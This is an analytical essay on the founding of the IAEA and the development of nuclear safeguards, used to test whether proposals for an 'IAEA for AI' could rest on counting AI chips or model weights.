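# The origins of the IAEA, nuclear material accountancy, and whether AI has an equivalent that can be counted

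## Fissile material, AI computing and the argument from one to the other

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear plants to check that governments do not turn the material in them into weapons. It was founded in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons must now accept its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which such countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Since 2023, people including some heads of AI companies have called for an "IAEA for AI", a similar body that would inspect the development of advanced artificial intelligence.

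IAEA inspectors spend most of their effort counting uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one or the other. How far the comparison with AI holds depends on whether AI has something that can be counted to the same effect, and it is far from obvious that it does.

### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom of the right kind, releasing energy and more neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. Fissile material is material that can sustain this process, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (The numbers distinguish isotopes, variants of one element that differ slightly in weight.) A bomb needs this material in a concentrated form that does not occur in nature. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, ranks obtaining it as the hardest step in making a nuclear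 weapon. Designing and assembling the bomb is simple by comparison.

There are two ways to get fissile material, and one is enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them using their small difference in weight. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift outwards, and the gas left near the middle, very slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine in a long chain. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) gives a figure above 90 per cent for weapons.

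Reactor fuel is closer to a bomb than those percentages suggest. To reach 4 per cent, a plant starting with the same 1,000 atoms has to discard about 825 of the 993 unwanted ones, since 7 is 4 per cent of 175. Reaching 90 per cent means discarding only about 167 more. A factory making ordinary fuel has therefore already done roughly five-sixths of the sorting, although this sum is idealised because a real plant loses some uranium-235 along the way. Baker points out that an operator can also rearrange the same centrifuges to make weapon-usable uranium.

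The other way uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in a few steps, into plutonium-239, so an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium whether or not its operator wants it. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To separate it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium is a different element from uranium and reacts differently. This work must be done behind heavy shielding. Some power industries reprocess used fuel to recycle the plutonium into new fuel, but separated plutonium is also what a weapons programme would want.

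A country can own an enrichment or reprocessing plant for legitimate reasons, and an inspector cannot tell from the plant what its owner intends. The inspector can, however, track the material. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are unusually well suited to tracking because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

The IAEA's system for tracking nuclear material is called safeguards and covers its inspections, records and measurements. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to compare the declaration with their own measurements. They leave seals and cameras behind so that they need not re-measure everything each time. If they can locate all the material, none of it has gone into a weapon. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, describes the result as confidence that safeguarded material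 has not gone to weapons-related uses and that nobody can use safeguarded plants to develop weapons. Inspectors are guarding against diversion, the removal of declared material from its declared peaceful use, and they judge a shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly one bomb's worth. Counting the declared stock does not reveal material or plants that a state never declared. To find those, according to Baker, the agency relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services.

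### Training, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. They train a language model mainly by having it guess the next word in a stretch of text, comparing the guess with the real word, and adjusting all the weights slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. The final weights sit in a file. That file and its software make up the model, and anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run it.

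Each nudge is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips. These are specialised data-centre processors, often called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from video-game hardware.

In this field, "compute" means computing power, and it can refer to either of two easily confused quantities, the number of chips somebody has (a stock) or the number of operations those chips perform (a use of the stock). If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and 1,000 chips take 1,000 days to perform the same number. The number of chips therefore limits how much computing their owner can do in a given time, but it does not show what the owner computed.

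Training also takes data and algorithms. Baker, who was looking for something that treaty inspectors could verify, chose chips because data and algorithms are harder to track.

### Where "an IAEA for AI" came from

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the comparison famous, but others had already called for an international agency. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel called for a global, neutral, non-profit "International Agency for AI" in an article in *The Economist*. An essay for the foreign-policy think tank CIRSD says that Marcus and the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury also pushed for a body like the IAEA, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined them.

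Altman compared AI regulation to the IAEA in public on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Senator Dick Durbin had asked how an international authority could regulate everyone involved in AI fairly, when even a great American agency would have no control over what came from abroad. Durbin had set the nuclear examples aside because government was involved in nuclear technology from day one. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman granted that the idea sounded naive, then said, "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought it workable for two reasons related to hardware, the chip supply chain and the limited number of competitive GPUs, and because of the power the United States has over the companies concerned.

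Six days later Altman and two of OpenAI's other leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the idea in writing. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short OpenAI post about future systems far more capable than any that existed then, says the world will probably need "something like an IAEA" for them. An international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. Projects below the threshold would be exempt. The post's reason for this oversight is that a technology that may pose an existential risk can't be governed only by reacting after the event. Its only sentence on feasibility says that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

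Another remark in the same post is in tension with that sentence. The post's three signatories argue that nobody could easily stop superintelligence, because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of actors building it is rising fast. Enriching uranium, by contrast, does not get cheaper every year. If the computing that a dangerous system needs keeps shrinking, a compute threshold may soon have to be lowered.

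António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea on 12 June. He told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA (Xinhua, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023) and that he planned to begin with a high-level advisory body. His reason was that AI's developers were themselves the loudest in raising the alarm and had compared the danger to nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). His support carries political weight, but it is not an independent judgement of the risk because it rests on the developers' warnings.

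Specialists in nuclear policy, including Stewart, Afina and Lewis, objected within weeks, but the proposal has persisted. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, says that in October 2026 Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race for the most advanced AI might end. Of these, he reportedly favoured an international body modelled on the IAEA, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's consumption of computing power.

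### The argument, set out in steps

None of these people offered a worked-out argument, and one would not expect it in a Senate answer or a company post. The following is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for the nuclear precedent to give the AI proposal real support.

1. An international inspectorate can be founded before any catastrophe.
2. Nuclear inspection became workable because it rested on a countable stock, that is, a quantity of something that a state can declare and that inspectors can measure and later check again, so that a loss shows up.
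3. Advanced AI depends on a stock with the same relevant properties.
4. States would accept having that stock counted.
5. So an IAEA for AI could work.

One clear case is enough to support Premise 1, and the case offered is the IAEA. It would not count if the agency's founding depended on a disaster, and the obvious candidates are Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Afina and Lewis name deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for creating the agency, and Baker notes that governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of the danger, whereas some of the risks from AI were still speculative when he wrote. The case would also fail if the inspectorate that governments set up in 1957 had no real powers until after a disaster. A shock, meaning an event that changes what governments will accept without itself being a catastrophe, would not refute the premise. The Cuban missile crisis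 of 1962, which Baker credits with bringing world leaders to negotiate, was a shock in this sense because nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it can be false even if nuclear inspection has a very good record. The results may have come mostly from spies and satellites, or from pressure that powerful states put on weaker ones, with counting as respectable cover. The premise can be tested against cases in which a state's declared material added up while it ran a secret weapons programme. If such cases are common, and something other than the count exposed them, the countable stock explains less than Premise 2 implies. A weaker version of the premise, that counting was necessary but never sufficient, might still be true.

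The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and most of the disagreement is about it too. The premise requires a stock that is countable and is a chokepoint, meaning an input that every route to the dangerous product requires and that few actors can supply. AI has two serious candidates, chips and model weights, and only one of them needs to qualify. To rule out chips, one would have to show that somebody could train a dangerous model with few of them or with ordinary consumer hardware, or that large numbers of AI chips are easy to hide. Weights would not qualify if a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, because a recount would not reveal the theft.

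Afina and Lewis reject the comparison, arguing that AI is general-purpose, is essentially software, and has nothing that corresponds to the special materials of a bomb. Baker, by contrast, thinks inspectors could adapt nuclear material accounting to AI chips, and he describes the chip supply chain as highly concentrated and the nuclear one as relatively dispersed. But he concedes that AI has no obvious counterpart to the particles that enrichment plants release, which inspectors can detect some distance away.

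Premise 4 is a prediction about governments, so history cannot settle it, but the precedents are better than one might guess. Baker recalls that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The premise would fail if a useful count required more intrusion than states have ever accepted, such as access to source code or models, which nuclear inspectors never had to ask for. It would also fail if the states with the most chips refused.

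"Could work" has to mean something like "would notice a serious breach early enough for other states to do something about it." All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because inspectors might know where every chip is without knowing what the chips are computing. The agency could also succeed even if premises 2 and 3 are both wrong, because it might do useful work by testing models or auditing companies, with no stock to count. It would then have much less in common with the IAEA than its nickname implies.

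## How the agency was founded, and whether a disaster prompted it

Governments tried twice to put nuclear energy under an international body. The first attempt, which began within six months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, failed. The second produced the IAEA. Premise 1 depends on the IAEA being a case of governments acting before a catastrophe, so it matters what changed between the two attempts.

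### The attempt of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission to plan for peaceful nuclear energy and the elimination of atomic weapons. US Secretary of State James Byrnes needed a policy to bring to the commission, so he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Acheson called in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The two groups produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

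The consultants concluded that inspecting plants which national governments otherwise ran as they liked would not be "an adequate safeguard" (quoted in Fischer, 1997, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). They wanted an international authority to own or operate everything that produces fissile material, and to license and inspect the rest. Fischer writes as an insider, having helped negotiate the IAEA's founding treaty and then worked for the agency for decades.

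A big advantage of ownership over inspection is that inspectors don't have to judge a government's intent. If no government may own an enrichment plant, the existence of a government-owned plant is itself a violation.

The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN commission in June 1946, kept international ownership and added penalties. Violators would face "condign punishments", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would surrender its own bombs only at the last stage, once the controls were working.

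Within a week Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, and only then discuss controls. Soviet officials considered international ownership an unacceptable limit on sovereignty, and they would not give up the veto. Each schedule suited the side that proposed it. Baruch's would have let the United States keep the world's only bombs while an international body took over Soviet nuclear industry. The United States would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's schedule before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

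The Soviet Union was in fact building its own. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. When Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946, he won by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Goldschmidt (2006), in *When the IAEA was born*, adds that the first Soviet reactor had started up four days earlier, which Western delegates learned only years later. (Bertrand Goldschmidt was a French chemist who attended these talks and later led France's delegation at the conference that founded the IAEA.)

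In June 1947 Soviet delegates proposed a more modest scheme, in which governments would keep their plants, report on them and admit inspectors. Fischer considers it somewhat like what the NPT required twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected it as inadequate. In 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

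### Eisenhower's fuel bank

While the commission was still negotiating, the United States tried to preserve its monopoly on the bomb. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred Americans from sharing even industrial nuclear information with other countries, and the US, British and Canadian governments bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

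On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the main nuclear governments, including the Soviet Union, each hand over some of their natural uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would keep the material in a well-guarded bank and give it out for peaceful purposes, especially generating electricity in regions short of power. As the governments handed over more material, they would have less left for weapons.

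He presented this as a way round the argument over inspection, saying the plan could begin without "the irritations and mutual suspicions" that any attempt at a worldwide inspection system would cause. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential paper prepared for the 1956 conference, notes that he did not explicitly mention safeguards. It adds that the need for them was at least implicit, since someone would have to stop the material from flowing back into weapons.

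Inspection aside, equal deposits in the bank would have taken a larger share of the smaller stockpile. If, to use invented numbers, one country had 1,000 units of bomb material and its rival had 100, a deposit of 50 each would take a twentieth of the first country's stock and half of the second's. The Soviet Union had less material than the United States. The United States eventually promised 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. Fischer says this central element of Eisenhower's plan "came to nothing".

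The United States stood to gain from the speech even if the bank never opened. The State Department paper credits the speech with countering the "considerable success" of a Soviet propaganda campaign to ban nuclear weapons, and with winning the United States unusual goodwill. Officials had little reason to invent a propaganda motive in a confidential document. The paper also describes a genuine humanitarian wish to share the technology. Fischer reports that American companies were starting to fear losing nuclear business to British and Canadian ones. Similarly, Goldschmidt writes that other governments might have built up a nuclear trade without the United States because its own secrecy law kept it out.

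### Why Moscow came round

Soviet leaders were dismissive at first. When Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opened talks in January 1954, they wanted the agenda to include a promise never to use nuclear weapons as well as the agency, and by April they were insisting that the promise come first. They also objected that power reactors make plutonium, so an agency that spread them would increase the world's supply of bomb material. Goldschmidt notes that the Americans had made the same argument in 1946.

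It was a good argument. Gerard Smith, an American official who was present, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had understood the technical facts better than Dulles had. Smith wrote that when Soviet officials asked how the United States would stop such material from spreading, the best available answer was that "ways could be found".

On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet government that it would go ahead with the agency with or without Soviet participation. American diplomats began drafting a Statute, the agency's founding treaty, with friendly governments. There was little point in setting aside American material without Soviet deposits, so the diplomats reduced the bank to a clearing house that would match countries wanting fuel with countries willing to supply it.

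The Soviet position then shifted in stages. In November 1954 Soviet officials stopped insisting that a weapons pledge come first. On 18 July 1955 they agreed to join the negotiations and offered their 50 kg. In August, experts from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent the diversion of material from civil plants. On 1 October a Soviet note supported an agency that would take custody of fissile material and employ its own inspectors, though with "due observation of sovereign rights". The State Department paper calls this a radical change and suggests that the Geneva meeting may have helped cause it.

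That is only a guess, and there are other plausible reasons. Stalin had died in March 1953. The agency was going to exist anyway, and if the Soviet Union had stayed out, it would have left the United States to dominate the agency. Soviet leaders also saw a chance to gain political influence and contact with foreign scientists, and they already had a nuclear aid programme to expand. The Statute also protected them by sending questions of international security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

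### Help in return for inspection

Eight governments wrote the first full draft: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Several were included because they produced uranium. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined for a second round in Washington between February and April 1956, and a conference in New York that autumn settled the final text.

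By itself, membership in the agency carried only two duties, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), a law-review article by two men who had worked on the American side of the talks. A member had to pay its share of the administrative budget, and it was supposed to pass on whatever information it judged would be helpful. Joining did not oblige a state to admit inspectors.

Inspection started with a state's request for help. A government that wanted a research reactor and the enriched uranium to run it would submit a project to the agency's Board of Governors, which would consider whether the project was useful, practicable and safe. If the Board approved, the government and the agency would sign an agreement setting out what the agency would supply or arrange, what the government would pay, and which safeguards would apply. The government would promise not to use the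 help to further any military purpose, and inspectors would check that it kept the promise. They could inspect only what was "relevant to the project or arrangement", a phrase that India got into the agency's statute, so they could not inspect the country's other nuclear plants.

Inspectors could gain access in two other ways. Two governments that had made a nuclear deal with each other could ask the agency to police it, and a state could ask for inspection of its own activities. Thailand proposed the second option at the New York conference, clearly with American encouragement in Fischer's view. The more cynical delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would inflict safeguards on itself. Thailand's option later became a legal basis for inspection under the NPT.

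Where safeguards did apply, Article XII of the Statute made them strong. The agency could examine and approve the design of a plant, demand operating records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing used fuel. Inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involved the safeguarded material or equipment. They had to report any violation to the Director General, who had to tell the Board. The Board could order the state to comply, and had to report a confirmed breach to every member and to the United Nations. It could also cut off assistance and demand the material back.

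Bechhoefer and Stein call these inspection powers "truly unprecedented" and note that delegates argued surprisingly little about them. They also saw the obvious weakness that recovering misused material would depend on the state that had misused it.

Fischer describes grave doubts among American officials in 1956 about whether effective safeguards were technically possible. They discussed "spiking" nuclear material with substances that give off gamma rays, to make it easier to track, but this proved impracticable. One task force estimated that a single moderately sized chemical plant, presumably for reprocessing, would need 40 full-time inspectors. Governments therefore agreed to found the inspectorate before anyone had a proven method of counting nuclear material. The lack of such a method for AI does not rule out founding an agency, although it might be a reason to expect the agency to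 fail.

### India's objections

The countries that already had the bomb would never need the agency's help, so they would never have to accept its inspectors. Many developing countries resented this. *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a study based on archives in several countries, describes their fear that the agency would institutionalise "atomic colonialism". Uranium producers and future recipients of aid often opposed each other as blocs, while American and Soviet negotiators sometimes got on surprisingly well.

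India, represented by the physicist Homi Bhabha, led the opposition. Bhabha opposed safeguards on natural uranium because he thought they would divide the world in two. Countries with no uranium of their own would have their industry permanently inspected, while countries with weapons programmes could use uninspected stocks and keep their industrial secrets. He also objected that safeguards would extend from the uranium to any plutonium it produced in a reactor, and then to whatever that plutonium was used to make. A country that accepted help once, to get started, might therefore remain under safeguards indefinitely.

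Bhabha's most interesting argument was that supplying a country with safeguarded uranium could free its own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country has 10 tonnes of uranium, which it needs for its power stations, and the agency supplies another 10 tonnes under safeguards. The country can now run the power stations on the agency's uranium and use its own for weapons. Inspectors could account for all the uranium they are responsible for even though the agency had helped the country build a bomb. Bhabha therefore proposed that the agency help only countries with no nuclear weapons programme. India had its own reasons for wanting light safeguards, since it planned to run a reactor on natural uranium, but the argument is sound whatever his motives. It applies to any inspectorate that counts only part of what a country has.

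A dispute over plutonium nearly made the conference fail. The draft let the agency decide how a country could use the plutonium from a safeguarded reactor, and require the country to deposit the rest with the agency. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board of Governors, dominate the countries they helped. The Soviet Union's allies had sided with India, and the Soviet Union joined them on 19 October 1956, the day delegates were due to vote on Article XII. Goldschmidt feared either deadlock or a narrow American win. He and his Swiss colleague August Lindt proposed that a country could keep as much plutonium as it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building. The plutonium it kept would stay under safeguards, and only the surplus would go to the agency.

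The American delegation asked for 48 hours and took the proposal to Dulles. By the night of Sunday 21 October the Americans, British, Canadians and Indians had all accepted it, and India dropped its demand to exclude countries with weapons programmes. Article XII passed unanimously the next day, and on 23 October 81 states approved the whole Statute. A state could vote for the inspection powers and never be subject to them, so the unanimous vote is less impressive than it sounds. The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, after 26 states had ratified it.

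### Whether a disaster prompted it

Three easily confused kinds of event might prompt the founding of an agency like this one. In an accident, a technology harms people unintentionally. In an attack, someone deliberately uses a weapon to kill people. A large accident or an attack on a city is a catastrophe. The third kind is a rival's advance, such as a successful bomb test, which may frighten a government without hurting anybody. This is a shock, which premise 1 allows.

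The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were deliberate, and by Fischer's figures they had killed about 210,000 people by the end of 1945. They are unlikely to have been the immediate cause of the IAEA, because the attempt at control that immediately followed them failed and the successful one began eight years later. *The Creation of the IAEA*, a summary from a University of Vienna research project, also treats the 1953 speech as the turning point rather than the bombings, although it passes over the serious effort of 1946.

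The bombings were still relevant. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Roosevelt in July 1944 to confide in the Soviet Union about the bomb, and a group of American scientists on the bomb project called for an international agreement or agency in June 1945, before the first atomic bomb was exploded. Both appeals failed. They are weak evidence about what warnings can do, because they were made in secret and in wartime, but this history contains no example of a warning succeeding on its own. By 1953 everyone at the UN knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, and Eisenhower could convey the power of the new hydrogen weapons by comparing them with the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

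Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weaker form. Governments founded the IAEA after a catastrophe had already happened, but without waiting for a new one, and before any country had been caught turning civil material into a bomb. Founding an AI agency before AI has done comparable harm would require governments to act earlier than they did in the 1950s.

Castle Bravo is the best candidate for an accident that prompted the IAEA, but it happened after work on the agency had begun. It was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year. Eisenhower had proposed the agency in a speech twelve weeks before the test, and Dulles had opened talks with the Soviet ambassador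 in January.

There is little sign that Castle Bravo helped the negotiations along. Eight weeks after the test, Molotov handed Dulles a memorandum that mostly ignored the American outline of the agency and repeated the demand for a weapons ban. The State Department's account of the negotiations does not mention the test. Alarm about fallout led instead to a UN committee to study the effects of radiation on health, which the United States proposed to deflect India's call for an end to all nuclear explosions. Fischer explains that Western governments thought the IAEA should not deal with fallout from military tests.

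The Soviet test of August 1953 fits the timing better. The 1949 test had shocked American officials, some of whom had expected their monopoly to last up to 20 years, but no proposal for an agency followed. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested what the United States believed was a hydrogen bomb. The device was really a fission bomb with a boosted yield, so part of the shock came from a mistake. Eisenhower seems to have thought of a common pool of fissile material the next month, and he gave the speech in December. The test cannot be the whole explanation, since a panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had been reviewing nuclear policy since April 1952, and both countries had new leaders by the spring of 1953.

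Someone who thinks fear led to the agency's founding can make a strong case from what Eisenhower was reading and saying. Oppenheimer's panel warned that the Soviet Union might soon have enough weapons and bombers to destroy 100 key urban industrial targets and so win a third world war. The panel wanted the two powers to limit their forces until neither needed to fear a knockout blow, and the bank was meant to move them toward this. Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the world "simply must not go on living in the fear" of nuclear war. Fear also explains why the agency has inspectors. American officials doubted whether the United States should join at all without effective safeguards, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought it less dangerous for three countries to have atomic weapons than for more than eighty to have them.

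The case for self-interest starts from what governments did. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960 while the bank stayed empty, which is hard to explain if fear of the arsenals was the main motive. The parts of the plan that survived into the Statute were those that offered someone a benefit. American companies could expect export markets. Both superpowers wanted the gratitude of developing countries, and Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union brought atomic power to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle". The recipients expected electricity. Strauss had predicted that it would be "too cheap to meter", and speakers at the Geneva scientific conference of August 1955 presented nuclear power as a short cut to prosperity.

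Based on this record, I think interest explains more of the agreement than fear does, because fear was just as strong in 1946 and led to no agreement.

The offer of reactors and fuel was new in the 1950s. It came with inspections because of fear that the bomb would spread, but most of the 81 states had no bomb to give up, and their only reason to admit inspectors was to get the help. They overestimated how much help they would need, so the agency had little to inspect in its first years.

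## From inspecting single projects to inspecting a whole country

The agency that opened in Vienna in 1957 could inspect only what it had supplied or what governments invited it to inspect, and for several years it had nothing to inspect. Fischer wrote thirty years later, in *Looking back*, that it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Its supplies were supposed to come from Eisenhower's fuel bank, which stayed empty. Even a full bank would have had few customers, because there was a glut of uranium by 1957 and nuclear electricity was much further from being competitive than Eisenhower had imagined. According to Roehrlich (2018), in *Negotiating Verification*, a study based on the agency's archives, the idea of a fuel bank revived only with plans for one in Kazakhstan, which opened in August 2017.

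### Suppliers with their own inspectors

In the 1950s, a government that wanted a reactor could ask the United States directly. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) explains that Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets Americans cooperate on nuclear energy only with countries that have signed an agreement requiring specified safeguards. The early agreements were bilateral, and American officials inspected what the United States had supplied. Some material moved without inspection. For example, in 1962 and 1963 Israel and South Africa notified the IAEA of deliveries of ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel, covered only by a promise of peaceful use.

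The agency's biggest loss was Western Europe, the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union that was planning to use nuclear power on a large scale. Six countries there, including France and West Germany, had formed their own nuclear body, Euratom. In 1958 the United States agreed to help Euratom build nuclear power stations and to let Euratom do its own inspections of them. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General and a former American congressman, protested to Eisenhower by telegram. The US representative on the agency's Board warned Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

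Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead anyway. According to Fischer, they cared most about tying a democratic West Germany into Western Europe. They also had a practical argument, since Euratom was already running a comprehensive inspection system and the IAEA had none. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also meant that the Soviet Union could not learn about West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most, through the agency. Soviet delegates therefore had little reason to help develop IAEA safeguards, and they sided with India and other critics.

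### Rules for reactors and shipments

Canada and Japan set out to break the deadlock. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor called JRR-3, and in January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved safeguards written for that one reactor. Nobody wanted to repeat the process for every shipment, so the Board spent the next two years on general rules, which it approved in January 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular").

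INFCIRC/26 covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Since a power station turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, this excluded any reactor generating more than about 33 megawatts of electricity. Fischer quotes a description of the text as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a Norwegian research reactor that ran at practically zero power.

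In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union changed its position mainly because it was worried about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Its relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and its relations with China had collapsed.

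With both superpowers in favour, the Board expanded the rules quickly. It extended them to reactors of any size in 1964 and replaced them in 1965 with a clearer text, INFCIRC/66, which it approved unanimously. It added reprocessing plants in 1966, and conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

The agency also began to take over inspections from the United States. American officials decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended nuclear agreements, except those with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected strongly at first, preferring American inspectors they knew to strangers who might come from a hostile country. They gave way because they still depended on the United States for nuclear supplies. This is some support for premise 4, that states would accept having the stock counted, but these states accepted it as a condition of getting supplies they needed.

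### Two reactors side by side

The final version of these rules, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), kept the Statute's three routes to inspection: supply by the agency, a request from the parties to a deal, or a state's own offer. Inspection then spread, as Bhabha had feared, from a safeguarded reactor or its fuel to any plutonium made with them. But it could begin only with something that had been supplied or submitted.

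Imagine a country with two identical reactors on the same site. It bought the north reactor and its fuel from abroad, under an agreement that requires IAEA inspections. Its own engineers built the south reactor, which runs on uranium from a local mine. Each reactor makes 20 kg of plutonium a year. After five years, the inspectors have accounted for all 100 kg from the north reactor. The south reactor has made another 100 kg, which they have no right to see. The country could turn that plutonium into bombs without breaking its agreement with the IAEA.

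Now suppose a foreign intelligence service finds 10 kg of plutonium in one of the country's military laboratories. The country has broken its agreement if the plutonium came from the north reactor, but not if it came from the south reactor. The inspectors go back to the north reactor, find everything in place, and correctly report that no safeguarded material is missing. They can't add up the country's plutonium and look for a shortfall, because they have figures only for the north reactor.

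Under INFCIRC/66, if safeguarded fuel was mixed with other fuel in an otherwise uninspected reactor and contributed less than 30 per cent of the fissile content, only the same share of the new plutonium came under safeguards. If a fifth of the south reactor's fissile content came from safeguarded fuel, the agency would be responsible for 4 of the 20 kg of plutonium the reactor made that year, and the other 16 kg would not be counted.

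### One account for the whole country

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, closed this gap for the countries that joined. China's first nuclear test in 1964 had added to the pressure for a treaty. Under Article III, each "non-nuclear-weapon State Party" must accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material, regardless of where the material came from or whether it is inside a major nuclear plant.

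The article left the details to a later agreement between each country and the agency. In June 1970 the Board's Safeguards Committee, open to every IAEA member, began work on a model agreement. Forty-eight states took part, and the committee finished INFCIRC/153 in about eight months. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

The first paragraph of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* contains the central promise, which lawyers call the basic undertaking. The state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material is mainly natural uranium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The safeguards are only for verifying that the state does not divert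 this material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The next paragraph gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it.

In the imagined country, the same accounts now cover both reactors. Suppose the country starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, makes 40 kg and exports 30 kg. It should end the year with 210 kg. If inspectors find only 200 kg, then, measurement error aside, the country has to explain the missing 10 kg, whichever reactor it came from. The exported 30 kg should also appear as an import in another country's accounts. Failing to report the 10 kg in the military laboratory would now itself be a breach of the agreement.

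This is a closed national account, in which everything that enters or leaves is recorded. A count can describe a whole country only if "countable stock" means an account of this kind. Uranium and plutonium were just as easy to weigh in 1961 as in 1971, so the physical properties of the material can't explain the difference between the two systems. Premise 2, which says that inspection became workable because it rested on a countable stock, therefore needs the added condition that inspectors are entitled to count all of the stock. An AI agency that counted only the chips sold under its own agreements would have the two-reactor problem, however easy chips were to count.

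The rules themselves left some nuclear material out of the account. Uranium exporters on the committee won an exemption from inspection for uranium concentrate, the product of the mines, although states still had to report exports of it. A state could also follow a formal procedure to withdraw material for a military use that the treaty allows, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. It couldn't exempt an enrichment or reprocessing plant by calling it military, because the committee considered neither process intrinsically military.

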